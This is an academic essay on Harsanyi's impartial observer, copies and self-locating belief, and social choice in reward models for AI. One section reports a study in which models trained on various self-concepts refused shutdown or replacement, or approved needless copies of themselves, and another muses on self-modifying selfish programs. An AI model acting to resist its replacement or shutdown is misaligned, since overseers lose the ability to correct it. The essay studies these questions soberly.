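Suppose Ann's yearly welfare rises steadily from 2 to 8 in one state and falls from 8 to 2 in another. The two lives contain the same welfare levels in a different order, so a lottery over years ranks them equally if each year has a fixed value. Many people would prefer the life that improves. In *The Time-Process and the Value of Human Life (Part II)*, Talbot notes that how people judge a life depends on when good things happen in it, and argues that moral growth is possible because an individual is a unity through time. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) defends the view that how good a moment is for someone depends on what happens at other moments.

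Someone who favours moments could accept Chappell's view and value Ann's last year more when it follows a steady improvement, and the lottery over years could then favour the rising life too. But the observer was supposed to care only about the moment she is in, and Ann's earlier years matter to her only if she sees them as her own. Projects raise the same difficulty. Ten years of tedious research may be worthwhile for Ann because they lead to a book, but a being that exists for only one of those years will never see the book.

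Temkin (2009) argues that adding up moments is often a deeply implausible way to value even one life. He discusses J. M. E. McTaggart's case of an oyster-like creature with hardly any pleasure but an extremely long life. A million oyster years worth 1 each add up to 1,000,000, while 80 human years worth 10 each add up to 800. If lifetime welfare is a sum, the lottery over lives favours the oyster's life. The lottery over years favours the human life by 10 to 1, but it would also favour a life of one year worth 10 over a life of 80 years worth 9 each. The observer can avoid both results by valuing each life as a whole. Harsanyi's premises allow this, because a person's preferences between possible lives needn't follow the summed value of the moments in those lives.

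The case for lives also rests on compensation. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, describes parents who could move to the city so that their disabled child can have an arduous treatment. The child would lose friends and the pleasures of the countryside, and Steuwer thinks the parents may move only if the benefits to the child outweigh these losses. If a sibling would bear the burdens instead, Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly move even if the burdens are somewhat greater than the benefits to the disabled child.

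Suppose the burdens come to 10 and the benefits to 8. A lottery over moments rejects the move in both families, and so does a lottery over lives that averages lifetime sums. The example therefore doesn't support Harsanyi's formula, but it does support treating lives as the units, which lets us give extra weight to the disabled sibling, who is worse off overall. If moments are the units, the extra weight goes to the worst moments, including the hardest weeks of an only child's treatment, even if that child will later be glad of it. Steuwer argues that the separateness of persons remains important even if personal identity is unimportant.

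Temkin suggests that people may have confused compensation with moral balancing. A later benefit can compensate Ann for an earlier burden because both are hers, but it doesn't follow that her life is as good as the sum of its moments.

### Whether a moment has preferences

Acceptance requires the observer to rank states as j does, and j has so far been a whole person. If j is a year of Ann's life, it has the preferences Ann holds during that year, but many of them are about other times. At 30 she may want to finish her book and enjoy a long retirement. If the observer adopts such preferences in every year of Ann's life, the observer returns to the lottery in which X was worth 340. To get 5 and 6, the observer must give up Acceptance, ignoring what Ann at 30 wants for the rest of her life and counting only how well that year goes. A single second of experience is even less likely to have a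 complete ranking of gambles. The observer would need a measure of its welfare that doesn't depend on choices, as for a hen or a baby.

Acceptance is also hard to apply to whole lives, because people's values change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, who is considering a binding promise to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He wants to make the promise now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. An observer who has to rank these options as Fernando does must choose between his present and future preferences.

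Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. This requires a common scale, since doubling the retired Fernando's utilities could reverse the result. So the problem of comparing Ann's utilities with Bob's also arises between the selves of one person.

In another of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and working in conservation, and knows that police work would probably make her value conformity more. This adds a further difficulty, because the selves whose utilities she has to combine depend on which job she takes.

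### Living every life in turn

The observer could have all the lives or moments instead of a chance of one. The American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis proposed in 1946 that we should assess value to several people as if one person had all their experiences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*. In *The Case for Longtermism*, MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life in order of birth, travelling back in time after each death to begin the next. The traveller would reach the present after about 100 billion lives, lasting some four trillion years in total. If humanity survives for a million years, even with a tenth of today's population, 99.5 per cent of the traveller's life is still to come. MacAskill uses this thought experiment to argue that improving the long-term future should be a key moral priority.

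In X, the traveller would live for 100 years with a total welfare of 500. In Y, she would live for 80 years with a total of 480, so she prefers X if she wants the larger total. The totals are the same whether she divides her experience into lives or years. Caution about risk also makes no difference, because she is certain to live every life. In the earlier example, a cautious observer chose welfare levels of 4 and 4 over 9 and 0. The traveller would choose 9 and 0, as a utilitarian would, because she would get a total of 9 instead of 8.

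But the picture supports summing welfare only if the traveller values her enormous life by adding up the value of its parts. Harsanyi derived addition from axioms about gambles. The traveller faces no gambles, so she needs another reason to add and a measure of welfare that doesn't come from gambles. If she does add, she has to accept the repugnant conclusion, which for her is McTaggart's oyster life on a larger scale.

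C. I. Lewis himself denied that the value of a life is just the sum of the values of its parts. He compared a life to a symphony, whose value is not simply that of its movements taken separately. Carter, in *C. I. Lewis and the immediacy of intrinsic value*, takes Lewis's phrase "a life found good in the living of it" to mean a judgment about the whole life, looking back over it. A traveller who judged her life this way might care whether history gets better or worse, even if the total value is the same.

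A review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in The Philosopher calls the picture "an allegory, not an argument" and observes that it presents a duty to future people as if it were a duty to oneself. In his essay, MacAskill offers it as a way of treating other people's interests like one's own. Rawls had already objected that C. I. Lewis mistook impersonality for impartiality, at least where justice is concerned. In X, a traveller who lives both lives has Ann's 80 years as compensation for Bob's 20, whether they come before or after. Bob has no such compensation, and an impartial judge can consider his complaint without treating him and Ann as one person.

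## Agents that can be copied

Ann has to set aside her knowledge that she is Ann to take up the observer's position. A software agent might really be uncertain which agent it is. If somebody copies it and runs both copies in identical surroundings, neither can tell from its memories or experiences which copy it is. Like Lewis's two gods, each could know every fact about the world except its own place in it.

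In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Elga imagines this happening to a person. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his battlestation on the moon when he gets a message from people who never lie. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr Evil cares nothing for his duplicate, but Elga argues that he should surrender, because he is as likely to be the duplicate as Dr Evil.

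Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they share a possible world and the individuals marked in them can't tell from the inside which of the two situations is theirs. Under his indifference principle, similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. He doesn't extend the principle to centred worlds in different possible worlds, because people would then have to think it as likely as not that they were brains in vats.

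His argument concerns a man called Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about how confident Al should be of heads when he wakes:

- He should be 10 per cent confident, because he has learnt nothing about the coin.
- He should still be 10 per cent confident if he learns that he is Al.
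- He should also be 10 per cent confident if he learns only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second claim implies that being Al on tails is nine times as likely as being Al on heads. The third implies that being the duplicate on tails is also nine times as likely as being Al on heads. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45 per cent each, which leaves 5 per cent for each heads possibility. So Al should be 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

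The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a case in which the researchers let only Al wake up on heads and only the duplicate on tails. Al knew the night before that somebody would wake with his memories either way, so waking with them is no evidence of heads. A critic can reply that this assumes Elga's conclusion that the memories give Al no reason to think he is Al rather than the duplicate. Someone who thought the memories justified 70 per cent confidence in being Al if both people woke would say that whoever wakes in this case should be about 21 per cent confident of heads. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) objects that adopting an indifference principle normally means confusing uncertainty with risk. This resembles the earlier objection that an observer with no idea who she is may have no definite chance of being Ann, rather than a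 chance of one half.

Elga worries about a "brain race". Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should not surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands of brains of their own, and he with millions. The equal chances in Harsanyi's lottery have a similar effect, because an agent that made a thousand copies of itself would gain a thousand extra places.

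### What copying makes easier

Harsanyi's premises need much less defence when the people in the lottery are exact copies. Acceptance is easy to satisfy because the observer already shares each copy's tastes. Uniformity is also easy to satisfy because copies, unlike the banker and the shoemaker, value the same things in a life. Copies also don't have to work out how to weigh a gain for one against a gain for another. If the agent doesn't mind which copy it is, 10 units for either copy are worth the same to it.

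An agent that can be copied may care which copy benefits. Even identical agents can want different things. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Two selfish copies likewise agree on "everything to me" but disagree about who should get everything. Before the copying, the original may care only about whichever copy will keep its present body or hardware.

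On Parfit's view of survival, an agent about to be copied has as much reason to care about one copy as the other. Someone who thinks survival requires the same body will disagree. Elga's principle can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which copy an agent should believe it is, not how much the original should care about each.

It is also unclear how alike two agents must be to count as copies. If one spends a month on tax returns and the other spends it writing poetry, their tastes may come to differ, and each can tell which one it is. Elga's principle then no longer applies to them, and Acceptance and Uniformity again need defending. So the principle gives Harsanyi little help with Ann and Bob, who were never alike.

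### Before and after the split

Suppose an agent is about to split into two copies and must first choose between two rules. Under the first, the copy that wakes in room 1 gets 10 units of utility and the copy in room 2 gets 0. Under the second, each gets 4. If the agent cares only about itself and gives equal weight to waking in either room, the first rule is worth 5 and the second 4, so it chooses the first.

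The copies wake in identical rooms. Each thinks it equally likely that it is in room 1 or room 2, so each still prefers the first rule by 5 to 4. Then they read the numbers on their doors. The copy in room 2 now prefers the second rule by 4 to 0. It is no more selfish than before and its tastes haven't changed, but its preferences were impartial only while it didn't know which room it was in. If the copies can still change the rule, the one in room 2 will try to, unless a commitment binds it.

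This copy has a weaker complaint than Scanlon's Losers, who never took the gamble. It remembers choosing the first rule, so it can't object that it is being bound by a merely hypothetical choice. It could say that it isn't the earlier agent who made the choice, but this would be less convincing if it also claimed that agent's property.

A reply to Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar example. After an egoist splits, one copy must choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the split, the egoist has an even chance of becoming either copy, so it expects 1 unit if the chooser favors the other copy and only half a unit if the chooser favors itself. It therefore hopes the chooser will favor the other copy, but the chooser will also be an egoist and will take the 1 unit. This gives the original a selfish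 reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before it splits. People can hardly do this, but a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to.

### Armstrong's ticket

Armstrong asks what agents like these should do when the number of copies is also uncertain. The two anthropic assumptions, self-sampling and self-indication, give the agents different probabilities. He tries to find the right decision without choosing between the assumptions. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, what the agents want, and how their decisions are connected.

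In his example, a machine creates one copy of an agent if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each copy can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies are identical, either all of them buy at a given price or none do.

Suppose the price is £x and utility is proportional to money. An agent that adds up all the copies' gains counts a loss of x on heads and a gain of 2(1 − x) on tails. The expected total is

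½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. An agent that averages the gains counts only 1 − x on tails, so its expected value is

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x,

and it should pay no more than 1/2. At 60p, an agent that adds should buy the ticket and one that averages should refuse it, although they agree about the coin and about what the ticket pays.

Armstrong assumes that an agent who existed before the toss can commit its future copies to the price it thinks best, provided they remember the commitment and share its preferences. If the machine creates the copies from nothing, no earlier agent can make that commitment. Armstrong argues that this difference in history does not matter when the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same, so copies created from nothing should pay the same price.

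The agent that averages has the same problem as the self-sampling assumption, because its answer depends on whether it counts beings whom the coin doesn't affect. If it also averages over eight others who exist either way, the most it will pay rises from 50p to about 64p. This matches the 64 per cent credence in tails that the self-sampling assumption gave when the reference class included eight hens. Armstrong points out that changing the reference class is closely analogous to changing the population the agent averages over.

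Armstrong extends the theory to non-identical agents by having them look for what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. Suppose two similar agents must each decide whether to cooperate. If both believe they will decide alike, they will, because they reason in the same way. If both believe they will decide differently, they will still decide alike, so their belief will be false. Armstrong's agents adopt a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximise expected utility. He admits that when the agents differ, they also need an agreed way to divide the gains.

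### The selfish agent's price

The price a selfish copy should pay is harder to determine. Selfish copies have conflicting preferences, so Armstrong's principle about commitments doesn't cover them. To get a price, he also assumes that agents should make the same choice in any two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities for each agent.

Armstrong calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine makes only one of them, with an equal chance of each, and on tails it makes both. The table shows how Sleeping Beauty values buying the ticket in each case.

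| What she counts | Heads, she exists (¼) | Heads, Snow White exists (¼) | Tails, both exist (½) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all gains | −x | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Average gain | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Selfish, "psychological" | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Selfish, "physical" | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |

The two selfish versions differ only when Snow White exists alone. On the psychological version, Snow White has the same mind as Sleeping Beauty, so Sleeping Beauty cares about her as she would about herself. On the physical version, Snow White is a different individual, so her loss doesn't matter to Sleeping Beauty.

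*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a post by a writer using the name Beluga, argues for the higher price. Beluga imagines a gnome sitting in each of two cells before the toss. If a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises on the ticket. A person is twice as likely to appear there on tails as on heads, so a gnome that sees someone should think tails two thirds likely and advise paying up to 2/3. The gnome's existence doesn't depend on the toss, and it shares the person's goals, so Beluga sees no reason for the person to ignore its advice.

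But the gnome in the empty cell doesn't care what happens to the person in the other cell. A commenter on the post states this assumption explicitly, treating selfishness as indifference to worlds in which one doesn't exist. Someone who thinks an exact duplicate would be as good as herself can reject this assumption and pay only 1/2. Beluga was replying to Armstrong's earlier view that selfish agents should pay 1/2. The 2017 version of Armstrong's paper allows both prices.

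People have never had to choose between these two kinds of selfishness, because no one has ever been copied. So once agents can be copied, Harsanyi's starting point, a wish that things go well for oneself, is too vague to determine even the price of a ticket. Armstrong concludes that selfishness "is not a stable concept", since agents that could change their own definition of it would have a motive to do so. He also suggests starting with an agent's preferences and inferring a useful idea of identity from them, which reverses the usual order.

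### Where selfish values could come from

Wei Dai asks how anyone could build a selfish agent, and describes three designs. The first cares only about its own perceptions, as someone might care only about feeling pleasure. The second has fixed preferences about the world, including a detailed description of the individual it should favour. The third starts out caring about everyone, but whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If it is copied and then reads "room 2" on its door, it stops caring about the copy in room 1.

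The agents that care only about perceptions, or that narrow their concern as they learn, would not approve of their own design. Wei Dai tests them with a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for £100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent £10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth £4,950 on average. But both kinds of agent refuse to pay after seeing tails, because the £10,000 is no longer part of anything they care about. They would therefore have done better to turn themselves into agents that pay before the toss.

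The design with a built-in description avoids this, but Wei Dai thinks it can't explain human selfishness, since people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves. One reader replied that a brain could point to whoever has it, just as an address in a computer's memory refers to whatever that computer stores there. But if someone copies the computer, each copy's address refers to its own data, and the copies' interests conflict again.

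An updateless agent avoids the conflict by choosing a policy for every situation it might be in, without considering which one it is actually in, and then keeping to that policy. Before the split, "me" doesn't single out either future copy, so the agent has to rank policies by how well both copies do. If it chooses the policy that gives 10 and 0, the copy in room 2 will keep to it after reading the door. The procedure doesn't use preferences that change when a copy learns its location.

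However, an updateless agent needn't treat its copies equally. It could give nine tenths of the weight to the copy in room 1, as long as it fixed this in advance. This resembles Ann's wish that the person called Ann should be rich, which remained partial even when she didn't know who she was. So an updateless agent keeps the same ranking after it learns which copy it is, but it needs a reason besides being updateless to give its copies equal weight.

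Wei Dai also considers what a person should do if they discover that observation has narrowed their concern. They could freeze their current values, or regard the narrowing as a mistake and rewind it. Someone who rewound their values to before their first observation would no longer be selfish. This is close to Harsanyi's exercise, except that the person would actually change their values instead of only imagining that they don't know who they are. Wei Dai doesn't know which course is right.

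### What language models treat as themselves

Language models are the most familiar programs that people run in many copies, and it is not obvious what "I" refers to when one uses the word. It might be the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or an instance (one running process with its own conversation). It might also be a character that appears in many conversations. Harsanyi's average depends on the answer, since a thousand conversations with one model could count as one place in the lottery or a thousand.

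Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, surveys the rival proposals and argues that recognising a character doesn't show which is correct. Users may find a reply typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, without knowing which process produced it. The same character could also appear in different systems, and a system's character could change. Loi mentions experiments by Douglas and colleagues that tested whether models can adopt various boundaries for the self, but notes that a model's adopting a boundary doesn't show that it is the correct one.

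In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what models take themselves to be by training versions of five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several definitions of "I". The dialogues described what the model is and when it ends, but contained no preferences. They then gave the models imaginary choices, including whether to approve a plan to shut them down and hand their work to another system. The table gives average percentages across the five models.

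| Trained to identify with | Calls an identical copy itself | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Its model family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| Its running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Models that identified with their weights were mostly willing to end if an identical copy would continue, much as the psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty regards Snow White. Models that identified with their running instance mostly refused both replacements. The training also affected how often models approved an unnecessary copy of themselves, from 15 per cent of the time without it to 53 per cent for models that identified with their weights.

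These results suggest that developers can change a model's stated preferences about its own survival by changing what it takes "I" to mean. They are much weaker evidence about the preferences of models without this training, which almost never called a copy themselves and approved an unrelated replacement more often than an identical one. Hao and Ho acknowledge that they measured answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, not actions, and that they trained each version only once. They also didn't ask a model to choose between a benefit for itself and a larger one for its copy, which would test selfishness more directly.

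The evidence that language models have self-directed preferences is therefore weak. What a model says about itself may also be a poor guide to how it works. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) proposes measures, based on records of an agent's operation, to distinguish agents that talk like a stable self from agents that are organised like one. We also cannot infer selfish preferences from companies running many instances of a model in parallel. The instances may cooperate because they have the same instructions, or compete because they have different tasks, without any of them wanting something for itself.

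## Combining many people's preferences in an AI system

Exact copies can agree on what a gain for either of them is worth, but the people who use an AI system want different things from it, so its developers need a rule for trading one person's preferences against another's. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function, called a reward model, to these choices, then train the language model to give responses that score highly. If some annotators like long responses and others like short ones, the reward model must still give each response a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting these scores amounts to combining preferences, although the usual method treats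 disagreement as noise around one right answer.

The same problem arises when a system makes decisions that affect several people at once, such as who gets a kidney or a delivery of donated food. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rank such systems by a weighted sum of people's utilities. They base this on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which does not determine the weights.

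The impartial observer would weight people's preferences equally, ranking AI systems by the average utility of everyone they affect. But she would need to measure those utilities on a common scale, which developers seldom have.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) also arrive at the average in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, but without an observer. They divide users into types, each with its own rewards for the possible responses. In their model, a user's choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of one type's rewards has no observable effect. But it could change which type is worst off, and so change a ranking based on the worst-off type. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum is sure to avoid this problem. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes every response's weighted sum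 by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The constants cancelled out of Harsanyi's average for the same reason. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because they think unequal ones would need a strong justification.

### What a pooled reward model averages

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that someone prefers response y to response z is

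1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the reward. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It is about 73 per cent if y's reward is higher by 1, and about 95 per cent if it is higher by 3.

Suppose developers pool everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, and fit one set of rewards. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards, the best fit makes each response's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, both averaged over the responses it might face. If a response's predicted rate were too high, lowering its reward would improve the fit. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards rank the responses by how often they actually win. This is the Borda count's ranking, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional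 Preference Learning*, proved this for pooled data from people with different preferences.

They illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2, so the impartial observer would want it mentioned. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model gives higher scores to answers that omit it.

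Now suppose the low-income students gain only 2. Mentioning the grant then lowers average utility by 0.4. If people always choose the response they prefer, the comparisons are the same as before, so no method could distinguish the two cases using only the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited pooled comparisons, no learning rule can always rank responses by average utility.

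Harsanyi faced the same difficulty in comparing Ann's utilities with Bob's. Fitting a pooled reward model settles such comparisons without anyone discussing them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile, the share of the other responses that the person likes less. Everyone's scale then runs in equal steps from the bottom of their ranking to the top, whether they care much or little. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which is bad for the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

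A response's percentile depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose three people prefer response A to response B and two prefer B to A, so A wins 60 per cent of the time. Now add a slightly worse paraphrase of B. All five people prefer B to the paraphrase, and those who prefer A to B also prefer A to the paraphrase, while the other two prefer the paraphrase to A. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the paraphrase, an average of 70 per cent, so B now comes first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer.

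The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda count, because two of the three types prefer it to the short one and two prefer it to the long one. But it has the lowest average, so a utilitarian would regard choosing it as a mistake. Someone who worries about leaving one type with nothing might still prefer it, since it is the only summary that gives every type something.

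Shirali and colleagues found a similar difference in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The third of the four answers had the highest Borda count, while the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. But the researchers inferred the rewards from people's choices, so the averages also depend on their assumption that a group values an answer more if its members choose it more often.

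### Finding out how much people care

If people sometimes choose the response they like less, how often they do so is some evidence of how strongly they prefer the other. Someone who picks y over z 95 times in 100 seems to care more about the difference than someone who picks y 73 times. The Bradley–Terry model uses this to put everybody on one scale, where a unit is the gap between two responses that gives a person a 73 per cent chance of choosing the one they prefer. But a careful annotator will then seem to care more than a careless one whose preferences are equally strong, a defect shared by Edgeworth's just-noticeable differences.

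Shirali and colleagues prove that, even on this assumption, developers can't learn the average reward from pooled, anonymous comparisons. If developers know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person, they can make an approximate correction. If they have feedback from every type of person on every comparison, they can train the language model directly towards the highest average reward, but only by discarding the comparisons on which the types disagree. To use all the data, they must train separate reward models and then combine them.

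Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose by relying on people's comparisons of responses. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and β measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer. When β is 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time. At that level of reliability, if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5, so in some cases it achieves no more than about 40 per cent of the best average.

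When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the minimum. It can be far worse when developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they normally do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion near the minimum in both settings. It drops the single score and looks for a mixture of responses that does at least as well as any other permitted mixture in head-to-head comparisons. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much utility RLHF loses in practice. They also assume a common scale for utility, so they show that comparisons can fail to identify the response with the highest average utility even when that average has a definite meaning.

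Developers could instead ask people how strongly they prefer a response. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes measuring this by how much people would pay for it. This puts everyone's preferences in the same units, but the low-income students might need the information about the grant most and be able to pay the least for it.

People who know that stronger preferences count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One of them is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives the system that person's preferences. If everyone is equally likely to be picked, each person's chance of deciding equals the impartial observer's chance of being that person. The rule needs no common scale, because it never compares one person's gains with another's. But it can miss good compromises. Suppose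 Ann values three options at 10, 0 and 9, and Bob values them at 0, 10 and 9. Ann would pick the first option and Bob the second, so under random dictatorship each has an expected value of 5. The observer would pick the third, which gives both 9.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise a weighted sum of utilities while limiting how much any person or group may lose. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the system's decisions, which makes the calculation much easier. Limiting losses would give Scanlon's Losers some protection, but someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, and comparing losses again requires a common scale.

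### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

Another approach is to ask people to take up something like the observer's position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report an early test in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four players who earned money by harvesting trees from fields of different density. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants thought they were playing with humans.

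Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping some of the players. Under one principle, it collected as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the densest fields. Under the other, it helped the players who were worst off. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would have, and the rest chose afterwards.

Participants who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off in four of the five studies. In the first study, their estimated odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high as the other group's, and in the next three they were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The third study used a real-time game instead of a description, and in the fourth the researchers told participants that the other players were programs. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles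 with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. That study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result could also mean that words such as "disadvantaged" influenced the earlier choices.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now have earned more by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept to their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known it. Among people who had chosen the larger harvest and now had a reason to switch, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. So choosing without knowing their field seemed to make people more likely to stick with helping the worst off, but not with maximising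 the harvest.

Most participants who didn't know their field chose to help the worst off, whereas Weidinger and colleagues treat Harsanyi as predicting that they would maximise the total. Caution about money probably doesn't explain this, since the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5 per cent of the variation in their choices, and whether they mentioned fairness in their explanations accounted for about 51 per cent. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and anyone who has just helped the worst off is likely to mention fairness.

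If fairness motivated the participants, they weren't the selfish choosers that Harsanyi imagined. But developers who used this procedure would consult real people, who would probably care about fairness too. The participants also had only two principles to choose from, and all lived in the United Kingdom. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximizing the total.

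The 2025 and 2026 papers on RLHF instead start with the preferences of people who know who they are, and rely on the rule for combining those preferences to make the result impartial.

### Changing what goes into the sum

Several recent economics papers revise that rule or the preferences it combines. AI developers face the same choices, though the papers are not about AI.

One choice is whether to count people's preferences about other people's lives. By Acceptance, Harsanyi's observer adopts all of Bob's preferences, including any about what Ann may read. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, assumes instead that if two gambles differ only in what happens to Ann, society must rank them as Ann does. He proves that society must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities for their own outcomes, if society satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms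 and people's preferences about themselves are separable from their preferences about others. Bob's preferences about what Ann reads can then affect only the weights.

Mori also proposes setting the weights by how much people care about each other. Suppose Ann would give her own utility four times the weight of Bob's, while Bob, using the same units, would weight them equally. Society uses the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(4 × 1) = 2, so Ann gets twice Bob's weight. This method determines the relative weights, which Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not, but in this example Ann gets more weight because she is more selfish than Bob. The principle is also easier to apply to personal assistants than to a single model that treats everyone alike, because changing a shared model for Ann changes it for Bob too.

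Another choice is which options should affect the scale. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example with five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, x wins by 4 to 1 on the 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism. If the scale also covers possible but unavailable options in which one of the other four children dies instead, the extra toy takes up only a tiny part of the scale for each of those four, and y wins.

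Peitler and Schlag derive both methods from axioms. One method uses only the available options, and the other uses every possible option in a given setting. The example is a strong reason to prefer the second, but someone must again decide which options to include. In the Pell Grant example too, comparing only two responses makes a minor annoyance look as important as being able to afford college.

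*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) avoids comparing strengths of preference by combining people's choices instead of their utilities. In its theory, if everyone would choose one option more often than another, society must do so too. This supports judging a change in prices by the median person's gain or loss in money rather than the average. A few very large gains don't distort the median, but it also may not reflect how much some people have at stake. In the Pell Grant example, the median user loses 1 whether the low-income students gain 2 or 20.

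People can also disagree about the facts. Berens and Chochua, in *The Impartial Observer Under Uncertainty*, have the observer take on each person's beliefs along with their tastes. They discuss four American soldiers in Afghanistan who had to decide whether to release goatherds who might reveal their position to the Taliban. In Berens and Chochua's analysis, the soldiers could agree about which outcomes were better but disagree about how likely each was. The observer values each option as each soldier would, given that soldier's beliefs, then takes a weighted sum of those values. She never combines the beliefs themselves, so she avoids Mongin's result that aggregation can fail when people differ in both beliefs and tastes.

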